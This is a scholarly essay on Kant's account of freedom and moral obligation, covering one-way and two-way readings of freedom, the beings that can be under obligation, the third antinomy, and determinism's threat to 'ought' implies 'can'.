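Several recent scholars have nevertheless read Kant much as Reinhold did. Guyer describes freedom as the "ability to choose between alternatives". Ware explains that Guyer combines the distinction between legislative will and power of choice with the principle that "ought" implies "can". The legislative will issues an unconditional command, so the borrower can always choose to obey it. Kant also holds her responsible whichever way she chooses, so Guyer concludes that she must also be able to choose against the law. He thinks no other theory fits what Kant says about imputation in the *Religion*.

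The principle that "ought" implies "can" supports only the first of these capacities. The philosopher Uygar Abaci observes that it does not follow that someone who does right also had the capacity to do wrong. Ware adds that the moral law would send a mixed message if it forbade the borrower ever to lie and also revealed that she had a power to lie. Guyer's case for the capacity to do wrong therefore depends on imputation.

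Few texts seem to directly support the view that freedom includes the ability to do otherwise, and they come from students' notes. In notes from his 1785 ethics lectures, Kant says that a man under pressure from his impulses "can nevertheless act otherwise". Iain Morrisson takes this as evidence for the view. But Kant is discussing resistance to impulses, and he goes on to say in the same passage that a man is freer the more duty compels him. In notes from his lectures on religion, Kant says that a free human being must have the power to follow or shun the laws of morality, but some scholars consider these notes unreliable.

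Markus Kohl argues from the nature of imperatives instead of from blame. A holy will always does what it recognises as right, so it faces no alternatives. Human beings also have desires that can lead them away from what is right, so Kohl writes that in our case recognising the right reasons "cannot inevitably lead to right action". The borrower can see that she ought not to lie and still have the option of lying. On this argument, the option comes from human imperfection and not from freedom itself, so a holy will can be free without it.

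Kohl also insists that wrongdoing must be more than a logical possibility. He thinks Kant regards evil as a real opposition to the moral law, which fits Kant's use of −*a* rather than 0 for a will that lacks goodness.

### Freedom as a one-way power

In his 1984 paper *Kant's Compatibilism*, Allen Wood argued that freedom for Kant is the ability to act autonomously "even when we do not". People can always fail to act autonomously, but Wood denied that this possibility is part of their freedom. He pointed out that some possibilities result from a lack of power. A swimmer may drown, but drowning is not an exercise of her ability to swim.

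Ware develops this idea into an interpretation of Kant's whole theory, arguing that from 1781 onwards Kant consistently understood freedom as the power to begin an action from oneself, and the moral law as the law of that power. On this reading, Ulrich's objection fails because it confuses two kinds of necessity. In nature, each event necessarily follows from an earlier one. The moral law determines a maxim by being a reason for it, and this reason comes from the person's own will. The borrower therefore still controls her choice if she cannot regard lying as acceptable because she understands what is wrong with it.

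Ware also denies that Kant adopted Reinhold's view for a time in the early 1790s. In a footnote to the *Religion*, Kant says that God does not have to be equally capable of good and evil to be free. He adds that freedom consists in "absolute spontaneity", not in an action's lacking any ground. This footnote is strong evidence for Ware's interpretation because it comes from the work that Reinhold thought supported him.

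Ware explains why the borrower is to blame by arguing that a power can have a law and still be misused. When the borrower acts freely, she acts under the moral law, but she need not fully comply with it. Her lie is a corruption of her freedom. Ware cites an early note in which Kant says that evil actions "stand under freedom, but do not happen through it". Since people do wrong and the wrong is imputable to them, it must come from their freedom, even though Kant thinks we cannot understand how. Ware accepts this limit and does not try to explain the choice of evil further.

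This view is attractive partly because we often blame people for failing to use a power. To blame a nurse for ignoring an alarm, we need only suppose that she could have answered it, not that she has a special power of ignoring alarms. The borrower likewise could have told the truth.

But her lie involves more than a failure to act, since she works out what the lender wants to hear, names a date for repayment and signs the note. According to the incorporation thesis, she has also made her need for money a reason to lie. Ware agrees with McCarty that this thesis mainly concerns a person's choice of her basic character, so it does not show that she has a two-way power in each decision. The same question then arises about the choice of character. If a person adopts a character that puts self-love first, either she does this herself, which looks like an exercise of freedom, or it happens to her,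 which makes it hard to blame her.

Ware also gains no clear advantage over Reinhold by appealing to what we cannot understand. If something obstructed the borrower's reason, her lie resembles the wrongdoing that Schmid described. If nothing explains why she misused her freedom, Creuzer could call the misuse chance. Ware can reply that an act may lack an explanation we can understand without being a matter of chance, but Reinhold could have given the same reply.

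Korsgaard holds a similar view. In correspondence with Ware, she described evil as "a form of unfreedom that we freely choose" and compared it to jumping away from our own freedom. This is hard to make consistent, because freely choosing unfreedom is itself a choice against the moral law. Scholten (2020) argues in *Kantian constructivism and the Reinhold–Sidgwick objection* that constructivists like Korsgaard, who base moral requirements on the agent's own rational activity, are committed to two key premises of the objection. The problem therefore concerns contemporary moral theory as well as the interpretation of Kant.

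The labels make Ware's and Kohl's views seem further apart than they are. Ware accepts that wrongdoing is always an option for beings like us, as long as "option" does not mean an ability. Both think that the borrower could have told the truth, that it was possible for her to lie, and that she is responsible for lying. They disagree about whether the possibility of lying is part of her freedom.

The two views disagree about what makes someone freer. Suppose the borrower becomes so honest that she could no longer bring herself to lie. She is then freer than before on the one-way view, but on the two-way view she seems to have lost an alternative that was part of her freedom. Ware also argues that perfecting a two-way power would mean choosing at random, but this does not follow. Judges have the power to convict or acquit, and they become better judges by using it correctly, not by deciding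 at random. Even so, Kant's remark that a man is freer the more duty compels him fits the one-way view better. On the whole, the texts favour Ware, although the two-way view explains more simply why the borrower is to blame.

### What obligation requires

According to the six-step argument, obligation presupposes a choice between duty and inclination. Some philosophers in this dispute would accept that conclusion, though in different senses, and others would not accept it.

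| View | Is the borrower's lie free? | What her obligation requires |
|---|---|---|
| Schmid | No | Awareness of the law, and ignorance of anything that may obstruct her reason |
| Reinhold and Guyer | Yes | A power to choose for or against the law |
| Kohl | Yes | A power to obey, and an option to disobey that comes from her imperfection |
| Ware | It is a misuse of her freedom, not an exercise of it | A power to obey, despite a tendency to fail |

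The argument's premises show at most that the borrower can act from duty and may fail to. The two-way view also requires the claim that a being can fail only if it has a power to do otherwise. Ware rejects this claim because a failure may result from a defect. For example, a pupil can get a sum wrong without exercising any special power to get it wrong.

This objection seems right about obligation. The borrower can have a duty to refuse the loan if she is able to refuse it and liable to accept it. Obligation then requires that she face both duty and inclination, but not that her freedom consist in a power to choose either one.

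Blame seems to require more than the power to follow the law, since a being with that power might fail only through mishaps, as a tired pupil does when he forgets to carry a digit. The borrower, by contrast, knows her promise is false and makes it because she wants the money. To blame her, we have to regard the lie as something she chose, and it is hard to do so without giving her something very close to the two-way power that Kant refused to include in his definition of freedom.

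## Which beings can be under obligation

The borrower has a duty to refuse the loan because she can refuse it for the sake of the moral law and because her need for money may lead her to accept it. Neither fact depends on her species. Kant writes in the *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* that the command not to lie holds for other rational beings as well as for humans. Any being is therefore under obligation if it can recognise the moral law and act because of it, and is also liable to stray from it. Human beings meet both conditions, but Kant also discusses several beings, real and imagined, that do not meet both.

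### Animals

Kant thinks impulse determines what an animal does, and he calls this *brute choice*. In the *Religion*, he describes instinct as a felt need to do or enjoy something one has no concept of yet, and his example is animals' impulse to build. A bird can build a nest without any idea of a nest, so it has no principle of nest-building to compare with a law.

A fox cannot break the moral law by killing a hen, because the law does not apply to it. Kant says in a footnote that an action resulting merely from natural laws stands in no relation to the moral law, so no command, prohibition or permission applies to it. It would therefore be as mistaken to say that the fox may kill the hen as to say that it ought not to.

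In the *Critique of Practical Reason*, Kant says that horses and dogs can arouse love, and a beast of prey fear, but that we respect only persons. When we respect a person, we respect the law her example shows us, and an animal cannot set such an example. On Kant's view, someone may love a dog for staying beside its injured owner but would be wrong to credit it with a sense of duty.

Kant assumes these facts about animals without investigating them. If an ape refused food because it recognised that taking it would be wrong, and could have taken it instead, it would be under obligation by Kant's own conditions. Even if an animal has no duties, people may still have duties in how they treat it.

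### A superb reasoner with no idea of duty

One might think that animals have no duties simply because they cannot reason. Kant holds that the ability to reason would not be enough. In the *Religion*, Kant distinguishes three original predispositions in human nature:

- *Animality* is a self-love that needs no reason. It includes the drives to stay alive, to have and care for offspring, and to live with others.
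- *Humanity* is a self-love that uses reason to compare. It leads us to judge how happy we are by looking at other people.
- *Personality* is the capacity to respect the moral law as a sufficient incentive.

"Humanity" here means only reason in the service of other incentives. Kant argues in a footnote that a being could have this kind of reason without having personality. Even "the most rational mortal being in the world" might always need some object of desire to move it to act. It might reason perfectly about how to get the most satisfaction without ever suspecting that there could be a law that commands absolutely.

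Suppose a being like this needs money and considers making a false promise. It estimates the chance of discovery, the value of its credit over forty years and the satisfaction the loan will bring, and it lies if it expects to gain more by lying. It could even work through the universal-law test and see that nobody would lend if everyone made such promises, but it would treat this as a fact about credit. The result would give it no reason to tell the truth when a lie was safe.

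Kant says that if we did not find the moral law within ourselves, no amount of reasoning would "subtilize it into existence" or win our will over to it. He adds that only this law makes us aware that we are independent of all other incentives and accountable for what we do. A being that reasons superbly but lacks this law therefore has no duties, whether it is an alien or a machine, and however much harm it does. An egoist who knows what morality requires but puts his own advantage first does wrong, even though he and such a being might behave identically.

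Kant was less cautious five years earlier in the *Critique of Practical Reason*, where he says that the moral law holds for all rational beings with a will. He infers that beings able to act on principles can also act on a priori principles, because only these have the necessity that reason requires. The superb reasoner acts on principles of prudence, so this argument would put it under the moral law. In the *Religion* footnote, Kant denies that we can draw this inference.

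In the footnote, Kant says that the inference fails "so far as we can see", and this qualification makes the two works easier to reconcile. He does not claim that a reasoner without morality exists, or even that one is really possible. Perhaps every being that can reason about means also has the moral law, but nobody can show this by analysing the concept of reason. This is why Kant separates rationality from the capacity for morality, and it fits his decision to start from our consciousness of the law as a fact of reason instead of deriving the law.

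The separation lets Kant concede to followers of Hume that reason may be only a servant of the passions in some possible mind. He denies only that this is true of ours. In the *Groundwork*, he had given a reason to doubt that nature would produce such a mind. If nature's purpose for a creature were merely its happiness, instinct would have guided it more safely than reason, whose plans for happiness are weak and deceptive. But this argument concerns what nature would be likely to do, so such a being, though badly designed, is still possible.

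Kant's account puts all human beings under obligation only if they all have the third predisposition. He says that no one can root out any of the three, because they belong to the possibility of human nature. It is hard to see what evidence could establish that everyone has the third. A man who says he has never felt bound by duty may be lying or mistaken about himself, but he may also be an exception. If he is, Kant would have to say that nothing he does is wrong, although other people could still restrain him as they would a dangerous animal.

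### A devilish will

Kant rejects two explanations of the source of human evil. Our sensuous nature "comprises too little", because a being with nothing else would be merely an animal. A reason that had thrown off the moral law would comprise "too much". A will cannot act without an incentive, so opposition to the law would itself have to become one, and the person would be a devilish being. Kant thinks that neither description fits us. Someone who lies to get a loan, for example, would gladly tell the truth if it served her as well, whereas a devilish being would lie because lying is wrong, even if the truth would get it the loan.

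On Kant's account, even what seems to be pure malice comes from inclination. He calls extreme forms of envy, ingratitude and spite "diabolical vices", but he traces them to the wish to be as good as others, which turns into a wish to be superior when we fear that others are trying to get above us. He also says that victors who boast of massacres enjoy their own superiority and the destruction they can cause. On this account, a spiteful man who ruins his neighbour's garden does it to bring the neighbour down, not for the sake of breaking the moral law.

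It is not obvious whether a devil would be under obligation, because Kant describes its reason as exempt from the moral law but also says that opposition to the law is its incentive. If its reason were exempt, it would owe nothing and its defiance would not be wrong. If it recognised the law's authority and defied the law for that reason, it would be under obligation and guiltier than any human being.

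Kant argues that reason cannot destroy the authority of its own law, because a free being exempt from that law would have the lawless will he had already called impossible. If this argument works, it shows more than Kant says, because it rules out reason exempt from the law in any free being, not only in humans. It does not rule out a being that acknowledges the law's authority and hates it. Kant thinks humans are not like this because even the most wicked of them do not renounce the law as rebels do, but that claim is only about humans.

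### The holy will

God's will, as Kant conceives it, can follow the moral law and is not liable to stray from it. To explain how it differs from ours, he distinguishes two ways an action can be necessary. An action is objectively necessary if reason requires it, and subjectively necessary if the being's own constitution ensures that it will act that way. In a holy will such as God's, whatever is objectively necessary is also subjectively necessary. For the borrower, honesty is objectively necessary but subjectively contingent, so the law has to constrain her. The *Groundwork* calls this constraint *necessitation*. "Ought" expresses necessitation, so it does not apply to a holy will, which needs no constraint.

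*Kant's Concept of the Holy Will* (Bresolin, 2024) quotes a student's notes from Kant's 1784–85 ethics lectures that draw the same distinction. According to these notes, the supreme being acts with moral necessity but has no obligation. If God made a promise, God would certainly keep it, but it would be false to say that God ought to.

In the *Critique of Practical Reason*, Kant says that the moral law includes even God, the infinite being, whose holiness places him above obligation and duty but not above all practical laws. God also does not make lying wrong by forbidding it. According to other lecture notes that Bresolin cites, Kant taught that God commands actions because they are good.

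Kant is less consistent about whether a holy will has maxims. The *Groundwork* describes a holy will as one whose maxims necessarily agree with the laws of autonomy, while the *Critique of Practical Reason* says that only finite beings have maxims. Bresolin reports Robert Stern's explanation that Kant calls a maxim a "subjective principle" in two senses. God can have maxims in the sense of principles on which someone acts, but not in the sense of principles valid only for the person who holds them.

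The British philosopher H. A. Prichard objected that even a perfect being would have a sense of obligation, because recognising a moral principle includes feeling obliged by it. W. D. Ross also thought that a holy will could act from a sense of obligation without any conflict with its other desires. This disagreement is partly about words. If "obligation" means only that a principle holds for someone, Kant agrees that God has obligations. But he would say that we have the feeling Prichard describes because the law restricts what we want, and that a being that wanted nothing contrary to the law could recognise the same principle without that feeling.

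| Being | Can it act because of the law? | Could anything lead it to stray? | Is it under obligation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | No | It has no law to stray from | No |
| Reasoner without morality | No | It has no law to stray from | No |
| Human being | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Devilish will | Unclear | Yes, defiance itself | Only if it recognises the law's authority |
| Holy will | Yes | No | No, although the law holds for it |

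### Whether a better person owes less

Even if only beings that may stray have duties, a person does not lose her duties by outgrowing her temptations. Suppose the borrower struggles with every chance to lie when she is thirty, but by sixty the idea no longer attracts her. She still owes her lenders as much honesty as she did at thirty, and a habitual crook would owe them no more than she does.

The objection fails because a person can be open to temptation without feeling it, just as a glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. The borrower at sixty is still open to temptation, because hunger or a threat to her family could make a lie attractive again. In the *Critique of Practical Reason*, Kant argues that every creature is open to temptation in this way. A creature depends on other things for its satisfaction, so it can never be completely free from desires. Because these desires have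 physical causes, nothing guarantees that they will agree with the moral law. Someone who thoroughly liked doing everything the law requires would have to lack even the possibility of a contrary desire, and Kant says that no creature can reach this stage.

The borrower's duty also does not shrink as she becomes less likely to lie. A duty requires only that she be able to violate it, so she and the crook have the same duty to be honest, even if he is a hundred times more likely to lie. Becoming more evil does not reduce a person's duties either. Kant says in the *Religion* that however evil someone has been up to the moment of choice, even if evil has become second nature, he still has a duty to improve and must be able to.

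Kant's reading of Genesis shows that a being can have duties without having a propensity to evil. Before the Fall, Adam is innocent and lacks the propensity to evil that Kant finds in all later human beings. He still receives the moral law as a prohibition, which Kant says is how the law must appear to any being that is not pure but is tempted by its desires.

Kant's argument about creatures seems to rule out the borrower's becoming holy, though in 1797 he mentions finite holy beings that cannot even be tempted. If she somehow did become holy, the moral law would still be valid, but it would no longer be a command for her. She still would not be permitted to lie, but she would no longer need her reason to forbid it.

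Kant warns people not to imagine that they have reached this point. He considers it presumptuous for them to think that, like volunteers, they can do good simply because they please, without needing a command. In his view, a person should try to come to love the law, but she can only get closer to this goal, not reach it.

### Whether a being that cannot do wrong is free

If freedom consisted in choosing between duty and inclination, God would not be free, because God has no inclinations and cannot act against the law. The medieval philosopher Anselm, in a line that Ware uses as an epigraph, held that God and the good angels have free choice but cannot sin, so the ability to sin does not belong in the definition of free choice. Ware thinks that Kant agreed. On his reading, a holy will that recognised a duty to keep a promise would have no freedom to break it, "and yet its freedom is still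 absolute". Its own law, and no outside cause, rules out breaking the promise, so it is free in both the negative and the positive sense.

Anselm's argument will convince only those who already accept that God is free. The philosopher Douglas Lavin argued in 2004 that a will that cannot go wrong must amount to "a strange sort of mechanism or automaton". Its principles would merely describe what it does, as physical laws describe the paths of the planets. Planets do not act on ideas, but Bresolin reports Patrick Kain's reply that God acts on ideas of goodness and justice, and that we cannot understand God's actions without them.

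Kain's reply seems right. Someone who understands a short proof may be unable to doubt its conclusion, but she is not a mechanism, because the proof is her reason for believing it. Lavin's objection still has some force, because people who follow a principle can usually make mistakes and correct them. It is hard to be sure that a being that could never make a mistake would follow a principle in the same sense.

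None of this requires God to exist. According to Bresolin, Lewis White Beck thought that the concept of a holy will makes sense, although accepting that such a will exists depends on belief in God. If a being can coherently be described as free and unable to do wrong, then the power to do wrong cannot be part of what "free" means.

A defender of the two-way view could answer that God's freedom and ours are different in kind. Ware reports that Kain and Christopher Insole start from a contrast between God, who always wills the good, and human beings, who sometimes fail to, and conclude that Kant defined our freedom partly as an ability to do otherwise. Ware objects that they don't argue for this step, and he holds that human freedom is the same in kind as God's but corruptible. The reciprocity thesis supports Ware, because Kant derives the moral law from the concept of a free will as such.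 If there were two kinds of freedom, Kant would have to explain why both have the same law. Kant also told his students that God's freedom is easier to understand than ours. This fits Ware's view, because in the human case we also have to understand how a free being can fail.

The moral law therefore holds for a being because it is free, and takes the form of a command because the being also has inclinations. A free being with desires has to choose between duty and inclination, and this situation makes obligation possible. Having to make this choice does not define freedom, unless one is willing to say that a God who cannot do wrong is unfree. But we cannot use the example of God to settle whether it would be fair to blame the borrower if she had no power to choose against the law, because God never does anything blameworthy.

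## Whether anything caused by nature can be free

Kant holds that impulses determine what a fox does but only affect what a human being does. He also holds that every event in nature, including human conduct, follows necessarily from earlier events. He writes that if we could trace everything we observe of a person's choices to its basis, we could predict each of her actions with certainty. The borrower's false promise would then result from her debts and her upbringing, which would in turn result from events before she was born. It is hard to see how she could still be free to tell the truth.

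### The third antinomy

An *antinomy* is a pair of contradictory claims that both seem provable. The third of the four antinomies in Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason* is about freedom. Its thesis is that natural causes cannot account for everything that happens, so there must also be causes that act freely. Its antithesis is that there is no freedom and everything happens according to laws of nature. Kant gives a proof of each that starts by supposing the opposite. The proof of the thesis runs as follows:

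1. Suppose that every cause works according to laws of nature.
2. Then whatever happens follows from an earlier state.
3. That state must itself have come about at some time. If it had always existed, its effect would always have existed too.
4. So it follows from a still earlier state, and so on without end.
5. The series of causes therefore has no first member and is never complete.
6. But the law of nature is that nothing happens without a sufficient cause.
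7. So the supposition contradicts itself, and some cause must begin a series without an earlier cause determining it to do so.

Transcendental freedom is the power to begin a series in this way. The sixth step is the doubtful one, because a determinist can answer that each event has a sufficient cause in the event before it and that the law does not require the series to have a beginning.

To prove the antithesis, Kant supposes that a free cause begins a series of events. Before the cause acts, it is in a state of not acting, and nothing about this state brings about the action. Two successive states of the same thing then have no causal connection. Kant thinks that experience is unified only if such connections are unbroken, so nobody could find freedom in experience, and it would be "a mere fiction of thought".

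Both proofs treat the events we observe as things in themselves. Kant says that freedom would be impossible if they were, because earlier events would be the complete cause of every action. But on his theory we observe only appearances, and a thing in itself could cause events in time without being an event in time. Natural causes would still explain every event, as the antithesis claims, and a free cause could underlie the whole series. The solution depends on placing freedom outside time, which Saunders calls peculiar in *Timeless Freedom in Kant*.

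Kant's example is a malicious lie that has caused confusion in society. We can trace it to the liar's bad upbringing, the company he keeps, a temperament insensitive to shame, and whatever provoked him that day. Even if we believe these causes determined the lie, we still blame him. According to Kant, we set aside his whole previous life and regard him as having started a new series of events. The causes we traced belong to his empirical character, and we blame him for his intelligible character.

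Kant says he has not proved that freedom exists, or even that it is really possible, only that nature does not contradict it. Pereboom (2025), in *Kant on Free Will*, explains the difference between containing no contradiction and being really possible with an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke. The idea that water is a chemical element contains no contradiction, but water is a compound and could not have been an element. Transcendental freedom might likewise involve no contradiction and still be impossible.

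### The freedom of a turnspit

Philosophers as different as Hume and Leibniz adopted an easier way to reconcile freedom with natural causes. On their view, a person acts freely when the causes of her action lie within her. In the *Critique of Practical Reason*, Kant calls this a *comparative* notion of freedom, and he calls relying on it a "wretched subterfuge". We say that a projectile moves freely when nothing is pushing it, and that a clock moves freely because it turns its own hands. By the same standard, human actions would be free because our own ideas and desires bring them about.

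Kant objects that if the borrower's lie necessarily results from earlier events, it results from something no longer in her power, because nobody can change the past. It makes no difference whether those events happened inside or outside her, or whether they were instincts or reasoning. Kant adds that even if she had always existed and owed her existence to nobody, she would still at every moment be continuing a series of events that she never began.

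Leibniz had spoken of a spiritual automaton, driven by ideas as a material one is driven by matter. Kant replies that if our freedom were of this kind, it would be no better than "the freedom of a turnspit", a meat-roasting device that keeps turning by itself once wound up.

Kant returns to machines a few pages later, when he asks whether human beings can be free if God created them. If our actions in time were the actions of things in themselves, he says, each of us would be a figure that God had built and wound up, like the flute player, one of the mechanical figures that made the French engineer Jacques de Vaucanson famous in the 1730s. Self-consciousness would make such a figure "a thinking automaton", and it would be deluded if it mistook its feeling of spontaneity for freedom. Kant avoids this conclusion by arguing that God creates things in themselves and so does not cause actions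 in time, which are appearances. The argument is rather quick, because a creator who makes a thing in itself would seem to determine what it is like, including how it will choose.

A follower of Hume will say that the turnspit is an unfair comparison. The borrower would have refused the loan if she had expected the lender to find her out, while no argument would make a turnspit stop. Kant can accept this difference, since his point is that neither the borrower nor the turnspit has any power over what set them going. The follower of Hume then has to deny that control requires such power. A pianist, for example, controls the keys even though she got her skill from teachers she did not choose. This seems right about control in the everyday sense, but it is less clear that such control is enough to make someone deserve punishment. Kant thinks the comparative notion of freedom fails on this question.

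### The thief

Kant applies his own solution to a man who has committed a theft. The theft was the necessary result of earlier causes under the law of causality, but under the moral law the man ought to have left it undone, which implies that he could have. Kant thinks both judgements are correct. The thief has a past he cannot change when considered as an appearance, but as a thing in himself he is not in time, so nothing comes before the determination of his will. His entire life in time is then the effect of a character he gives himself, and he can rightly say that he could have left the theft undone.

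Kant finds support for this in conscience. A man may describe an old misdeed as an oversight, or blame bad habits he acquired through neglect, but he cannot stop blaming himself if he knows he was in his right mind at the time. He may feel remorse decades later, when it can no longer change anything. The English philosopher and chemist Joseph Priestley, who believed that everything we do is determined, called repentance absurd, and Kant praises him for his consistency. Kant himself considers the pain legitimate because, when we judge by reason, it matters only whether the deed was ours, not how long ago we did it.

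Kant says that if we knew all of a person's motives and every outside influence on them, we could predict his conduct as reliably as an eclipse and still maintain that he was free. He reasons the same way about children who become wicked despite an education that did others good. People think of them as born villains and yet reproach them, and the children themselves consider the reproaches fair. Kant thinks the reproaches are justified because the children's constant misconduct comes from evil principles they have freely adopted.

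This last example will probably trouble a modern reader more than it reassures. Children may accept blame because adults have taught them to, and many people blame an offender less once they learn how he grew up. Kant needs these judgements to be true, but how commonly people make them is weak evidence of that.

### One self or two

Commentators disagree about what it means to regard the thief in two ways. On the *two-aspect* or one-world reading, which Allison defends, there is a single thief, whom we can consider as he appears and as he is in himself. On the *two-world* reading, the thief who appears and the thief in himself are distinct. In the passage on the theft, Kant ascribes freedom to "the same being as a thing in itself", which favours the two-aspect reading, though other passages favour the two-world reading.

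Pereboom objects that the two-aspect reading is contradictory because one self cannot both have and lack the property of being causally determined to steal. A defender can reply that natural causes determine the thief as an appearance but not as a thing in himself, just as a coin can look oval from one seat and round from another. But the coin is really round even when it looks oval. If the comparison holds, natural causes do not really determine the thief, and science describes only how he must look to human observers. Kant comes close to accepting this. The contradiction remains for anyone who thinks that science describes the thief as he really is.

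The two-world reading avoids the contradiction, but it gives the theft two sufficient causes: a free self outside nature and a chain of natural events that began before the thief was born. Pereboom finds it incredible that free choices would always match what natural laws have already determined, though he sees nothing incredible in a single match. In the long run, we would expect free choices to produce departures from those laws.

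Pereboom considers a solution based on the sixteenth-century Jesuit Luis de Molina, who thought that God knows what every possible free creature would choose in every possible situation. God could then have created only those free beings whose choices fit the laws God intended for nature. This solution requires a religious belief that many people do not share. Critics of Molina also deny that there are facts about what a merely possible free creature would do, as opposed to what it would probably do.

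Kant himself gives a simpler answer, which is that a person's intelligible character determines her empirical character. This explains why her free choice and her natural history agree. But if her choice helps determine her natural history, that raises the question of how far back her influence goes.

### Responsibility for the past

Natural laws connect the borrower's lie with events long before her birth. If she had timelessly chosen honesty, she would have told the truth, and either those laws or those events would have had to be different. She therefore seems responsible for the whole history that led to her lie, including wars and famines in which she had no part. Ralph Walker presents an especially dramatic version of this objection.

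In *The Scope of Responsibility in Kant's Theory of Free Will*, Vilhauer (2010) answers that each person is responsible for certain causal laws that govern only her own actions, not for the events that came before her. In *An Asymmetrical Approach to Kant's Theory of Freedom*, Vilhauer adds that a law may have just one instance if it concerns a type of event that happens only once. Suppose that the borrower's exact state of mind before she signs the note never occurs in anyone else, or in her again. Her timeless choice could fix the law that leads from this state to a lie. If she had chosen differently, the same state would have led her to tell the truth, and everything before it would have been the same.

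The proposal explains how the borrower could have done otherwise with exactly the same past, but its laws fit only some events. Vilhauer argues that events in her mind, as it appears to inner sense, can be rare enough to fall under such laws, but that events in her body cannot. When she speaks the lie and signs her name, her lips and hand presumably obey the same physical laws as everyone else's. If earlier physical events are enough to produce these movements, it is unclear what a special law for her mind could change. Nobody could use laws with a single instance to predict anyone's conduct, either, because there would be no earlier cases to learn them from.

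### How a timeless choice can allow for reform

Kant says that reason does not enter a state it was not in before, and that the intelligible character has no before or after. Yet people do seem to change. In the *Religion*, Kant says that a bad person has to undergo a change of heart and then improve gradually through constant effort. A change of heart seems to happen at a particular time, which a choice outside time cannot do. Allison considers this perhaps the most perplexing feature of Kant's discussion of moral life.

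In *The Change of Heart, Moral Character and Moral Reform*, Damstra defends Kant and holds that an intelligible choice of character is compatible with becoming good through a continuous struggle. A composer can write a piece that begins in a minor key and ends in a major one without changing her mind. Likewise, a single timeless choice could be expressed in a life that contains dishonest years, a turning point and a long effort to improve.

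This picture makes reform possible, but it is less helpful to someone who has not yet reformed. When a thirty-year-old thief hears that he ought to become honest, the command seems to require a new decision, but on this picture his one decision already covers the rest of his life. That decision has no date, so he is not waiting for its result either, as he would be if he had made it yesterday. Kant admits that he cannot explain how a bad person makes himself good, and infers that it is possible from the duty to improve. He makes the problem worse in the *Critique of Practical Reason*, where he describes the evil principles of supposed born villains as both freely adopted and unchangeable.

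According to Mariña, the theologian Friedrich Schleiermacher saw the opposite danger. He thought that belief in transcendental freedom makes people careless about forming their characters, because they imagine they can instantly undo the effects of a badly lived life. Kant's insistence on gradual improvement partly answers this worry, since it means the thief should expect years of effort.

Arthur Schopenhauer accepted Kant's distinction between empirical and intelligible character and concluded that nobody reforms. In an essay that won a prize from the Royal Norwegian Society of Sciences in 1839, he imagines a man in the street at six in the evening who tells himself that he could go for a walk, visit the theatre or run out of the city gate and never come back, but that he will just as freely go home to his wife. Schopenhauer thinks the man is wrong, because given his character and motives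 he can will only one thing, and he could have acted otherwise only if he had been a different person.

Schopenhauer still holds the man responsible, because he thinks each person's character expresses a will that is free outside time. A person can learn better means to his ends, but the ends stay the same. A thief might therefore learn that stealing does not serve his interests and never steal again, without becoming honest in Kant's sense. Kant's solution may well lead to this view if a timeless choice fixes a person's character for good. People would still be guilty of their wrongs, but there would be little point in telling them to become better, and Kant's account of duty depends on that command.

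### If nobody is free

None of these difficulties proves that transcendental freedom is impossible, but they make it reasonable to ask what would follow if no being had it. On Kant's view, nobody would have any obligations, because obligation requires transcendental freedom. He says that "ought" has no meaning when we look only at the course of nature. We can ask what happens in nature, but asking what ought to happen there is as absurd as asking what properties a circle ought to have. Uncaused natural events would not help, because he thinks they would only leave us subject to chance.

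The philosopher Ishtiyaque Haji reaches a similar conclusion without Kant's theory of the will. Elzein, in *Determinism, "Ought" Implies "Can" and Moral Obligation*, sets out a simplified version of his argument, which begins like this:

1. If determinism is true, nobody is ever able to act otherwise than she does.
2. "Ought" implies "can".
3. So if determinism is true, nobody ever has an obligation to act otherwise than she does.

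This already means that the borrower who lies violates no duty. It leaves open that a borrower who refuses to lie has a duty and fulfils it. To rule that out as well, Haji needs a further principle:

4. "Ought" implies "able not to".
5. So if determinism is true, nobody has an obligation to act as she does either.
6. So if determinism is true, nobody has any obligations.

Elzein accepts the argument's first three steps but rejects the fourth. She could not bring herself to saw off a healthy child's arms, even for money, and it would be strange to conclude that she therefore has no duty to refrain. She argues that it is unreasonable to demand the impossible, but not to demand what a person cannot avoid doing.

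Haji replies that without his principle we would have a duty to bring about whatever we cannot prevent. He thinks our duty is to bring about the best outcome open to us, and the sun rises tomorrow in every outcome open to us, so we would have a duty to bring about the sunrise. Elzein answers that our duties cover only what depends on our intentions, which includes sparing the child but not the sunrise. Her answer seems better than Haji's, because it rules out a duty to bring about the sunrise without also ruling out a duty to spare the child.

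Kant's premise that a being under obligation must be liable to fail is weaker than Haji's principle. It requires someone to be the kind of being that can fail, but not to be capable of every particular wrong.

Elzein also argues that the conclusion in the third step would make little difference to someone deciding what to do. She imagines Ada, who is alone with her rich uncle when he collapses. He was about to change his will in favour of his two small children, and if he dies today Ada inherits everything. Ada believes that nobody ever has a duty that they fail to fulfil, which implies that if she walks away, she had no duty to call an ambulance. But a man may die and his children may be left destitute, and these are her reasons for calling one whatever she believes about duty. She also has no evidence beforehand that she is unable to call.

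This is a good account of how Ada should deliberate, but a much less satisfactory one of what she has done if she lets her uncle die. Her failure to call would itself prove that she had violated no duty, and a theory with that result is incompatible with Kant's judgement about the thief. Pereboom suggests that we could still call such actions wrong or bad even if it were false that the person ought not to have done them. His example is a violent criminal whose crimes still seem wrong even though his genes and abusive childhood determined them. Kant could agree that the crimes were terrible, as a flood is terrible. But if they resulted merely from natural laws, he could not call them wrong, just as he could not call the fox's killing of a hen wrong.

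### Ways to keep obligation

Scholten offers one reply to the sceptic, which is to weaken "can" to mean what is possible for all a person knows. Pereboom points out that this seems to be enough when we tell someone not to steal, since we are trying to guide her choice. John Martin Fischer gives the example of a choice between two doors, with a million dollars behind one and a den of rattlesnakes behind the other. It would be ridiculous for a determinist to wait and see which door she walked through. Haji himself accepts that his argument does not apply to "ought" when we use it to guide action.

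Vilhauer thinks this sense of "can" is too weak for hard cases. He imagines that the prince in Kant's gallows example has demanded false testimony from the same man many times, and that the man has always given in after a struggle. If "you can refuse" means only that the man does not yet know what he will do, it stops being true once he gives in, and so does "you ought to refuse". The man would have to conclude that he was mistaken every time he thought he had a duty to refuse. Vilhauer expects that this would weaken his resolve the next time. The mere possibility of transcendental freedom avoids the problem, because it lets the man think he may have been able to refuse even though he did not.

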